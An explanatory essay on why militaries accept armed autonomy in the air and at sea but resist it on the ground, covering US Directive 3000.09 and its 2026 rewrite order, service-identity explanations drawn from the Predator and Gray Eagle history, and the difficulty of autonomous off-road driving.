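# Why militaries accept armed autonomy in the air but resist it on the ground

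## What armed autonomy is, and where it stands by air, sea and land

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Navies have relied on such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many warships carry against missiles, can open fire by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. Armies have moved far more slowly with robots on the ground, even when a soldier does the aiming. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq, small tracked vehicles that each carried a machine gun fired by a soldier by remote control. None ever fired at an enemy.

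Public argument tends to confuse whether a weapon has a crew with whether a machine chooses its targets. A Phalanx gun sits on a crewed ship, but once sailors switch it to automatic, its computer picks the missile to shoot down. A soldier would have chosen every target for SWORDS, which had nobody on board. SWORDS was therefore under closer human control than a Phalanx in automatic mode, yet it was never used in combat.

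### Degrees of control

The usual terms come from the US Department of Defense, and most of them depend on who selects the target. Remotely operated weapons, the simplest case, have no crew on board, and a human aims and fires them from a distance. With the Reaper, a large American armed drone, a pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, watch the video and release the missile.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that a human has selected. Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, its software may find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a small aircraft that waits over an area and then dives into its target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous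 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes how operators of its earlier versions did most of the flying and handed over control only for the final dive, when onboard guidance could chase the selected target even after the data link failed. Human Rights Watch (2023) also counts remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous, which fits the definition because a human selects their targets.

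An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, such as the Phalanx gun, selects and attacks targets while a human watches and can step in. The department wants the operator to be able to halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. But when a missile is seconds away, the decision that matters is probably the earlier one to switch the gun to automatic.

Some autonomous weapons have no human supervisor once they are in the air. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects an enemy radar by its emissions and destroys it. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, is a newer and less certain case. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and hit targets by itself where jamming has cut the radio link.

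Academic writers often describe the same scale by the human's position relative to a loop. A human "in the loop" must approve each target, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous class, and a human "on the loop" supervises and can intervene.

These classes are hard to apply in practice because a weapon's class depends on its orders as well as its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission under a supervising operator. Its chief executive said in 2023 that a human still makes the final decision on each target, so a drone that could be autonomous is used as a semi-autonomous one. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone operating in Libya without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets, which its manufacturer, STM,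 disputes. Any count of "autonomous weapons" in service is therefore uncertain, since outsiders can often see what a weapon is able to do but not which mode its owners permit.

Most armed drones and most armed ground robots are remotely operated. A human decides when to fire both the Reaper and the SWORDS robot, so unease about machines choosing targets cannot by itself explain why the US Air Force bought Reapers in large numbers while the Army gave up on SWORDS. The reason there has to do with the missing crew or something about the ground. The machine's choice of targets becomes the issue when Phalanx is compared with a ground robot that would pick its own targets. An explanation has to account for both comparisons, and several candidates account well for only one.

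### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed published policy on autonomous weapons, and much of the international debate uses its terms. Ash Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive was meant to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, less likely and less harmful. The Defense Department reissued the directive in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, played down the changes and attributed the timing to a rule that directives come up for renewal every ten years.

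The directive is internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles. The exclusion of mines matters when comparing domains, because armies long ago accepted buried mines, which go off with no human decision at the moment they kill. The policy applies to autonomous weapons whether or not they use artificial intelligence. On the day of the reissue, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted an official who pointed out that not all of them will.

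The policy's central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use a weapon. The department has never formally defined the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the setting. The surrounding text gives it some content. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must have controls they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements do not oblige a human to approve each shot. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding to switch a weapon on in a particular place, for a particular time, against a particular kind of threat.

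Officials and commentators regularly describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and a ship's gun in automatic mode would break such a rule. War on the Rocks has complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders also cite this nonexistent American requirement. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

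It does require three senior officials to approve any autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels, joined by the official in charge of research in the first round and the official in charge of buying in the second. In the first round they check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that credible test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second they want evidence from realistic tests, including tests of how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon must start the process again if its software, targets or setting change substantially. The Deputy Secretary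 can waive the whole procedure in cases of urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how much this review has mattered. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. By 2023 the department was declining to discuss particular weapons, and it has stayed quiet since. Just Security considers the natural interpretation to be that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the department has never directly denied using one.

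The exemptions from senior review show what the American military already finds acceptable. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they fire at equipment rather than people and are defending an occupied base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against an attack too fast or too large for humans to handle shot by shot. Phalanx meets these conditions, as do the automatic modes of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne missile defence, and Patriot, the Army's ground-based one. The department also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

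The 2023 text widened the exemption for defence. The weapon no longer has to be at the base it protects, so its supervisor may be watching over a network from somewhere else. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, the weapon may still fire with no human able to see what it is doing. The text also exempted supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the word "defending" could cover a lot. For example, a robot dog on a supply run could carry an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside.

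The department defined these exemptions by purpose and target, not by whether a weapon operates in the air, at sea or on land. A supervised gun that shoots down rockets over an army base gets the same treatment as one on a destroyer. A ground robot that a soldier aims and fires needs no senior review either. The directive also came five years after SWORDS went to Iraq. American policy on autonomy therefore cannot explain why remotely operated ground robots stalled, though it may have discouraged more ambitious designs.

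### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers artificial intelligence. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also make sure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action. It followed a public quarrel in February and March, when the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

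Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, objected within a week. Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the policy could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. He added that an ally whose citizens died in such an accident might withdraw American rights to land, fly over or station forces, and that an adversary who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* made the letter public, and Hegseth had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego the following week.

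Others thought the directive mattered less than the law. Horowitz, by then out of government, told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive did not greatly worry him, since the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could usefully legislate for the human role in decisions to use force. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already gone some way towards that. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft defence bill that it finished on 10 June would write both the senior review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. It would also require a means of stopping each weapon and a central record of failures and near misses. The draft still urged the department to "maximize uses" of the weapons. If the bill were enacted, the Pentagon could no longer drop the review simply by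 editing its own directive. Even before anyone proposed to loosen the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch had called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December no new directive had been reported, though the department may have finished one without publishing it, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The Pentagon has meanwhile acted on related matters. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November that requires officials to log any delay or refusal of a request to use weapons against drones as a "risk of inaction". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) covers plans for a single headquarters for the military's crewless weapons, due to begin work by 1 October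 2027. The timetable also requires the services to create career fields for robotics, which may affect adoption as much as the wording of 3000.09.

Written rules do not always match practice. In October, Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

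### The position in late 2026

The table takes in several countries' forces, and leaves out weapons that are still in trials.

| Domain | In service | Who fires | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Large armed drones such as the Reaper | A human at a distance | People, vehicles, buildings |
| | Loitering munitions such as the Switchblade 600, Harpy and V2U | A human selects the target for the Switchblade; the machine does for the Harpy, and reportedly for the V2U | Vehicles and positions; radars for the Harpy |
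| Sea | Ship defences such as Phalanx and Aegis | The machine in automatic mode, under supervision | Incoming missiles and aircraft |
| | Explosive sea drones, mainly Ukrainian | Mostly a human at a distance | Ships |
| Land | Air and missile defences such as Patriot | The machine in automatic mode, under supervision | Incoming missiles and aircraft |
| | Armed ground robots, chiefly in Ukraine | Mostly a human at a distance | Troops, vehicles, positions |

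Before the war in Ukraine, armies had repeatedly tested armed ground robots and cancelled them, so the last row would have been empty. Patriot complicates any claim that armies reject autonomy on the ground, because it is an army weapon that stands on land and can choose its own targets, though those targets are in the sky.

Writers explain this pattern in several ways. Some attribute it to service identity, and expect a service to resist whatever threatens the work its members regard as its core. Others point to controllability, because the sky and the open sea hold fewer obstacles and bystanders than a street or a wood, which makes a machine's behaviour easier for commanders to predict. A third view stresses accidents, since soldiers work close to their robots and a robot that fires on its own side can end a programme. Military need and price may explain more than any of these, if forces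 buy armed machines when they are short of people or time and the machines are cheap enough to lose. Critics of all four explanations argue that the target matters more than the domain, since militaries let machines fire at missiles and radars almost anywhere but hesitate when the target is a person.

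## Service identity as the explanation, and the record of armed drones

Service identity is the oldest of these explanations. Carl Builder, a RAND Corporation analyst, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that the American services buy what suits their self-image and then write strategies to justify it. In Builder's account, the Air Force cared most about aircraft and the technology behind them, the Navy about its ships and traditions, and the Army about its soldiers and their bond with the country. The Air Force was also the most anxious about its standing, because it had belonged to the Army until 1947 and still felt a need to justify its independence.

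This implies that a service will welcome an armed machine that helps its core people do work they value. It will deny resources to one that does their job for them, or that no community within the service regards as its own. Infantry and tank crews are the core of the Army. A ground robot with a machine gun would take over part of what they do, whereas a drone overhead mostly makes their work easier. The Army accepted armed drones sooner than armed ground robots, as this explanation would predict.

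The same reasoning seems to fail for the Air Force, which is run by pilots yet led the way in buying armed drones. Schneider and Macdonald (2025) set out to explain why in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and an Air Force reserve officer, and Julia Macdonald, a political scientist at the University of Denver, interviewed senior decision-makers, including the former Pentagon officials Bill Perry, Bob Work and Frank Kendall. They also read military doctrine and followed American investment across more than a century. Rhodes, reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army, notes that Builder's book is central to their chapter on the services.

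They count as "unmanned" almost anything that puts distance between a person and the act of violence, including mines, torpedoes, cruise missiles and satellites. This broad definition leads them to ask why the Pentagon ended up with large remotely operated aircraft while it neglected, for example, new kinds of mine. But it also means that their findings concern the absence of a crew far more than the machine's choice of target.

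In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the first episode of a Hoover Institution podcast that accompanies the book, Macdonald accepts that engineers needed radios, radar and computers before they could build a drone like the Predator, but argues that better technology does not explain why the Pentagon preferred remotely operated aircraft to long-range missiles. Money does not explain it either, since officials have to decide what to spend it on.

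Schneider and Macdonald argue that two beliefs shaped those decisions. The first is that a technology occasionally brings a sudden jump in military power, and states that adopt it early overtake the rest. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment from the 1970s into the Obama years, took the idea from Soviet writers. He had no weapons budget and spread the idea by commissioning studies, running war games and cultivating young officers and officials who later held senior posts.

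The second belief is that the American public turns against a war as American soldiers die in it. In the Hoover Institution's *Airland Unmanned Battle*, Macdonald traces this belief to officers who served in Vietnam and blamed televised casualties for the loss of public support. Later research qualifies it, suggesting that Americans tolerate losses better when they believe in a war and expect to win. Officers acted on the belief anyway, so the explanation does not depend on its accuracy.

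Schneider ranks identity above both beliefs. At the book's launch, hosted by the Hoover Institution in March 2025, she called it "the number one reason" for buying some technologies over others. In her view, the services fall back on identity in peacetime, and only a war or a determined champion inside the service changes that.

### Arming the Predator

The Predator was a light reconnaissance drone with a four-cylinder engine, a rear propeller and a top speed of about 120 knots, which made it an unlikely aircraft for fighter pilots to want. In *Predator's Big Safari*, Whittle (2011) used interviews and internal documents to reconstruct how it came to carry missiles. The paper gives the Air Force most of the credit, and its publisher is an institute that the Air Force Association founded.

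Ronald Fogleman, a former fighter pilot who became Air Force chief of staff in 1994, wanted the Predator partly because the service was retiring its last reconnaissance jets and needed something to fill the gap. According to the Hoover Institution podcast episode *American Primacy and the Information Revolution*, he warned reluctant Air Force generals that the Army and the Marines were close behind and might take the technology over. He later told Whittle that the Army had wanted the Predator but was not "passionate about it", so he may have exaggerated the threat to persuade them. In 1996 the Defense Secretary made the Air Force the lead service for operating the drone.

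Arming the Predator took longer. In 1996 the House of Representatives proposed $10 million for an experiment with drones that would launch guided weapons, but Pentagon officials opposed the idea and congressional negotiators dropped it. During the Kosovo war of 1999, Predator crews could see Serbian vehicles but had no good way to direct pilots to them. Big Safari, a small Air Force office that buys and modifies equipment quickly, fitted a Predator with a laser designator, which marks a target for another aircraft's bombs, and had it flying in less than three weeks. After the war Air Combat Command, which ran the Predator fleet, took the designators off because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had suggested the laser while commanding American air forces in Europe, was furious to learn of their removal when he took over Air Combat Command in early 2000.

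On 21 June 2000 Jumper chose the Hellfire, an anti-tank missile that Army helicopters carried, and told Big Safari to plan how to put it on the Predator. The missile was available at once, while the Air Force's own small bomb was six or seven years from production in quantity. Staff estimated that fitting the Hellfire would cost $485,000. Whittle thinks the urgency probably came from the White House, where officials were looking for ways to capture or kill Osama bin Laden.

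Schneider and Macdonald, in their podcast, give more weight to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which they say resistance to arming the drone gave way. But the order to arm it was by then fifteen months old. *Testimony of General (Ret) John P. Jumper* (Jumper, 2022), written for a Senate committee, also dates the decision to 2000. The attacks explain the scale of what followed better than they explain the decision to arm. On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in the car park of CIA headquarters in Virginia fired a Predator's missile in combat for the first time.

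James Roche, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 2001, recalls in the podcast that Air Force and Navy pilots would not accept remotely piloted aircraft that "blew up things", because crewed aircraft already did that. But other people had more ordinary reasons for delay. Air Combat Command was following its list of requirements. Officials had to check whether an armed drone would count as a banned cruise missile under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. CIA officials had no pilots' role to protect, but they also balked at paying for Predator flights over Afghanistan. Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force colonel and a leading expert on drones, doubted in 2000 that the Predator was reliable enough to have a future, and it remained unreliable for years.

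The pilots were also divided. Jumper and Fogleman, who did more than anyone else in uniform to bring in the drone and arm it, had both flown fighters. Schneider said at the launch that fighter pilots "got a bad rap" over drones, and on this evidence she is right.

### Gates and the demand for more flights

Robert Gates, who became Defense Secretary in December 2006, pushed the Air Force to fly more drones at once over Iraq and Afghanistan than it would have chosen to. He had little patience with services that were planning for other wars. In the Hoover Institution's *War Against Terror, the Predator Age*, retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan describes the daily pressure and remembers the service reaching 65 simultaneous orbits. An orbit is one drone kept over an area around the clock, which takes several aircraft and crews. Shanahan says the Air Force went along on the understanding that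 drones would not come at the expense of the crewed fighter force.

Michael Moseley, the Air Force chief of staff, kept arguing for more F-22 fighters. Gates replaced him in 2008 with Norman Schwartz, a special operations pilot who believed in drones. Schneider and Macdonald present the dismissal as a clash over the service's culture. Gates publicly blamed the service's mishandling of nuclear weapons and parts, which Shanahan also mentions, so the quarrel over drones was at most part of the reason.

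The Air Force's behaviour once the pressure eased is better evidence for the identity explanation. It was cutting its Predator and Reaper fleets by 2014, and Michael Horowitz pointed out that nearly twenty years passed between the Reaper and the Pentagon's next formal programme for an armed drone. Another explanation is that slow drones are easy targets for a country with modern air defences, and the Pentagon had turned its attention to China. Service identity and these strategic concerns probably both contributed, but the strategic concerns cannot explain why the Air Force was so slow to start on a drone that might survive those defences.

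Drone crews also struggled for status within the military. Rauch and Ansari, in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles*, studied how people in drone units cope when a technology disrupts the meaning they find in their work. In 2013 Leon Panetta, who followed Gates, created a medal for troops who affected combat from a distance and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans objected, and his successor withdrew it within about two months.

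### Two services with nearly the same aircraft

The best single piece of evidence for service identity is a comparison of two drones, the Air Force's Predator and the Army's Gray Eagle. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, made the comparison in *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014). General Atomics built both drones on the same underlying technology, and a lay person could hardly tell them apart, but the two services ran them in almost opposite ways.

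| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who flies it | Officers | Enlisted soldiers |
| How | With a joystick, in a mock cockpit | By giving directions at a console; the drone takes off and lands by itself |
| From where | Mostly the United States | Mostly the war zone |
| What the service resisted | Letting one person control several aircraft | Flying missions from home |

Each service's preference had a drawback. The Army needed roughly two more operators at home for each one it deployed, so that it could rotate them. An internal Army study in 2011 found that soldiers between deployments could fly additional missions remotely and provide more surveillance at very low cost. The Army did not adopt this approach. Scharre argues that soldiers see going to war as what soldiers do, and that this pride outweighed the study's findings on efficiency.

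The Air Force accepted remote flying but objected to software taking control away from pilots. It also insisted on the name "remotely piloted aircraft". Early trials in which one person controlled several drones had frustrated crews, mostly because the controls were poor, and in 2010 Gates directed nearly $50 million towards better ones. By 2014 the Air Force had not carried out his directive, and officials privately described the work as something for "the decade after next". The Army, whose officers do not define themselves by flying, was then about to field a station from which one soldier could control two Gray Eagles.

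The aircraft, wars and enemies were nearly identical, so the difference must come from the services. But services differ in more than identity. Scharre also writes that Army leaders feared the Pentagon might give their drones to the Air Force if the Army operated them as the Air Force did. An organisation without a strong sense of identity might act the same way to keep its equipment.

Both services bought armed drones and used them in combat. Identity shaped who flew the drones, from where, and how much the software did, but it did not keep the weapon out of either service. The evidence for that stronger effect is Scharre's observation that Army leaders praised ground robots in speeches but funded them mainly for bomb disposal, and talked of using them to carry supplies but rarely for combat.

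### Drones that fly beside fighters

Collaborative combat aircraft are jet-powered drones designed to accompany crewed fighters, carry sensors or missiles, and take risks that a pilot should not. They became a formal programme in the 2024 fiscal year. The Air Force chose them without wartime pressure, unlike the Predator in 2001 or the Reaper under Gates, so they are a clearer test of what the service wants.

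Two designs lead the first round. General Atomics flew its FQ-42 for the first time in August 2025, and the arms company Anduril flew its FQ-44 that October. The Air Force planned to choose what to produce in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and to have the drones in operational units before the end of the decade. On that schedule, routine use is still some way off in late 2026.

Onboard software flies the FQ-42 and FQ-44, working out the manoeuvres after a human assigns a task. The Air Force has separated basic flight control from "mission autonomy", the software that handles tactics, so that it can change one without rebuilding the other. It picked Collins Aerospace to supply the mission software for the FQ-42 and Shield AI for the FQ-44. Air Force officials have said that a human will authorise the use of weapons. The natural candidate is the pilot of the fighter alongside.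 Directive 3000.09 would require senior review only if the Air Force let the drones select their own targets.

All this fits Schneider's predictions at the launch rather well. She expected the Air Force to accept drones most readily if a pilot in a crewed aircraft commanded them, and to choose expensive drones resembling the fighters it already valued rather than cheap ones. President Trump introduced the F-47, the next crewed fighter, in similar terms. In a recording at the start of the Hoover Institution's *The Future Hands Shaping the US's Unmanned Arsenal*, he says it flies with drones, "as many as you want".

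One pilot directing several drones that fly themselves is very close to the idea that the Air Force refused to fund in 2014. Scharre had also listed air-to-air combat among the missions the services would not give to drones, and noted that the officer publicly calling for a drone fighter was a Reaper instructor, not a fighter pilot. Within about ten years the Air Force was paying for a drone fighter. Its leaders kept the pilot in charge, but service identity is evidently more flexible than a forecaster in 2014 would have guessed.

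### What the explanation has trouble with

The first difficulty for the service-identity explanation is that drones spread in a service whose pilots disliked arming them. Schneider and Macdonald's answer is similar in spirit to Builder's work. Hutto, in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, summarises it as insecurity: the Air Force, unsure of its place as an independent service, took over drones and their missions so that nobody else could. The podcast describes an earlier case. In the late 1970s, Air Force leaders stalled on cruise missiles until Congress and President Carter threatened to make them adopt the Navy's.

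This makes the explanation fuller but harder to test. Identity can be fitted to either result after the event, because love of flying accounts for resistance and fear of rivals accounts for adoption. A test would require someone to say in advance which motive will win. The two cases suggest that a service takes up a machine it dislikes when a rival or a superior is about to take the choice away. On the ground, no other service was trying to take armed robots away from the Army, so the Army could neglect them without losing anything. The Marines might have been such a rival, and Schneider expects them to adopt robots first, but their money comes through the Navy's budget.

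The wish to spare American lives explains the record less well. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the enemy rarely threatened American aircraft but killed thousands of Americans on the ground. If the aim was to keep people out of danger, robots should have replaced infantry on patrol well before drones replaced pilots. Horowitz raised a version of this objection with the authors at the launch, asking why the belief had not been enough to overcome identity. Schneider replied that the beliefs do not operate alone. Her example was John Warden, an Air Force planner in the 1991 Gulf War, whose case for precise air power succeeded because it promised fewer deaths and also fit the Air Force's existing view of its purpose. On that view, casualty aversion helps a machine gain acceptance when some service already has a reason to want it.

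Macdonald adds in the podcast that, as the wars went on, commanders came to value drones less for keeping pilots out of danger than for watching over everybody else. One orbit could warn a whole unit of ambushes for months. The Army did buy machines to protect soldiers, such as small robots that dealt with roadside bombs and automated guns that shot down mortar shells, but none of them replaced a soldier in a firefight. Yet Scharre reports that in 2014 the Army prohibited the use of crewless vehicles to evacuate the wounded. Few robots would seem to spare lives more directly or threaten the infantry's idea of itself less. Something other than identity was probably involved, perhaps doubt about whether the machines could be trusted.

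Rhodes, a reviewer who spent 25 years at RAND, thinks the book plays down what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but it could stay up far longer than crewed aircraft could sustain, which is what commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted. This objection is serious because that demand would have led any service to buy drones, whatever its identity. Hutto similarly complains that wars often seem to drive the book's story while the people in it react.

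Coventry (2026), reviewing *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the CIA's journal, objects that the book barely covers the agency, which leaves the book's thesis untested on the Predator, its most promising case. The CIA's journal has an interest in making this point, but the gap is real. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the agency bought two Gnat 750s, the drone from which the Predator was developed, in 1993, before the Air Force showed much interest. The first strike was later launched from an agency crew station. An organisation without a pilots' culture moved early, as the identity explanation would predict, but it also hesitated over the cost, which the explanation does not cover.

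The Army's record raises a similar doubt. According to the podcast, its largest plan for robots, Future Combat Systems, failed because Army culture favored new crewed vehicles above all. But Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military innovation, said in an interview that it failed because the Army could not build a network with enough capacity and the wars used up the money.

### Autonomous Warfare Command as a test

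On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters intended to spread robotic and autonomous weapons across the forces. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities". The nearest precedent is US Special Operations Command. Congress established it in the 1980s, after the services had neglected their special forces, and gave it its own power to buy equipment. The new command could in principle do the same for machines that no service wants.

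Hegseth blamed slow procurement, not service identity, saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." There is evidence for that explanation too. Mike Brown, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Schneider and Macdonald about an Army project to buy small reconnaissance drones for individual soldiers at a target price of about $1,000. After several years of adding special military features, the Army had a drone that cost $17,000, an increase that can be explained without anyone feeling threatened by drones.

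The command is due to begin work by October 2027 but is still mostly a plan. The 30 November memo that Vincent obtained gives the Pentagon until 31 December to consult Congress on the command's buying powers, and until 7 January 2027 to recommend a first commander to the president. A new unified command needs legislation, though according to the memo the Defense Secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The next secretary could take back delegated powers more easily than powers set in law.

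*US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a memo of 1 October, one day after Hegseth's speech, in which Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The memo gave no commander, location or opening date. The order looks a good deal like Fogleman's actions in the 1990s, when a service also claimed a mission as soon as somebody else might take it. But Telle wrote that he was acting on guidance from Hegseth's speech, so he may simply have been obeying it.

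In October the U.S. Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians, who will program, build and repair autonomous systems and advise commanders on using them. They are warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Fletcher (2026), in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, traces the job to a plan that Army special operations leaders announced in 2024. A senior warrant officer said that on a Special Forces team robotics "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for someone with another job.

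Careers matter to the identity explanation because people defend the work that gets them promoted. With their own career path, robotics technicians might in time become a community that wants robots, as pilots want aircraft. But a separate job could also let the infantry regard robots as somebody else's business. Ten technicians are too few to show which will happen.

The reorganisation allows some predictions. If identity is the main obstacle, adoption of armed ground robots should speed up once a commander outside the Army has money to buy them, and services that keep control of purchasing should keep favouring escorts, scouts and supply vehicles. Spending should also fall when political pressure eases, as it did for the Reaper. If the new command gets its money and powers and soldiers still leave the robots behind, the obstacle is the machines or the terrain.

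## Controllability as the explanation, and why the ground is harder for machines

If soldiers leave robots behind even when a new command pays for them, the problem may be the machines. According to the controllability explanation, militaries give work to a machine when they can predict what it will do, direct it and stop it, which is easier in the air or on open water than on land.

An aircraft at 5,000 metres has almost nothing to run into. Software can fly it by holding a height, a speed and a heading, as it does on the Army's Gray Eagle. If a large drone loses contact with its crew, it can circle or fly home along a stored route. A ground vehicle has to work out every few metres whether the next patch will bear its weight. Its operator can halt it, but a halted robot in a firefight is an easy target and may block the way for everyone behind it. Ground vehicles also operate much closer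 to the people they could hurt, including those on their own side.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that weapons which choose their own targets may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or over open ocean. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where the enemy hides among civilians and a soldier has to judge what people intend. Naval practice fits this view, although ships also let machines fire because a sailor would react too slowly.

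Purchases depend on how much control commanders and soldiers believe they have over a robot, which can differ from the actual control that trials can measure.

### Crossing open country

The car industry spent billions of dollars and many years developing vehicles that could follow roads by themselves, even though roads have edges, junctions and rules. A battlefield adds smoke, debris, churned earth and people trying to wreck the vehicle. *Uncrewed Ground Systems* (Hinton, 2023), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence research institute in London, describes the consequences. Hinton, a serving British Army officer, drew on interviews, published research and visits to exercises, not on experiments of his own.

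One of his examples is water, whose surface looks different from each angle and in each kind of weather, so sensors struggle to tell wet ground from a puddle, or a puddle from water deep enough to flood the vehicle. He also cites a study of the TAERO, a wheeled vehicle that can drive with or without a crew. The study found that autonomous driving worked at speeds up to 2.8 metres per second in unstructured surroundings, about the pace of a slow jog. In many of the trials he reviewed, soldiers moved faster than their robots.

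Research vehicles were already going faster than that. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called RACER in 2021 because autonomous military driving off-road had fallen behind autonomous driving on roads. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* attributes this to the complexity of the terrain and the need to cross it at useful speeds. *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (DARPA, 2023) describes how 12 vehicles made more than 55 runs with nobody on board during two weeks in the Mojave Desert in March 2023. They covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of ten miles per hour, with a top speed of about 25. A safety operator followed in another vehicle.

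The teams knew the desert from testing there a year earlier. Late in 2023 DARPA took two teams to Texas training grounds they had never seen, with no data from the area and no practice runs. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the vehicles still drove more than 150 miles among trees, ditches and creek crossings, at up to 30 miles per hour, and did equally well at night. These results are impressive, but the announcements omit how often a human had to step in.

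Soldiers have since operated the vehicles. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes an exercise in November 2025 in which the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, playing the enemy, sent them on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA's programme manager said that robots could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. In October 2025, Army engineers had paired a larger tracked version with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The programme manager also said that adapting the software to new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

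*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller university trials that do count the interventions. An all-terrain vehicle drove five courses totalling about 1.5 kilometres, and a human took over whenever it was about to enter dangerous ground or had committed to a dead end. Software that considered only nearby terrain needed 16 interventions. Software also trained to spot promising routes further away needed two, and averaged more than 4.5 metres per second.

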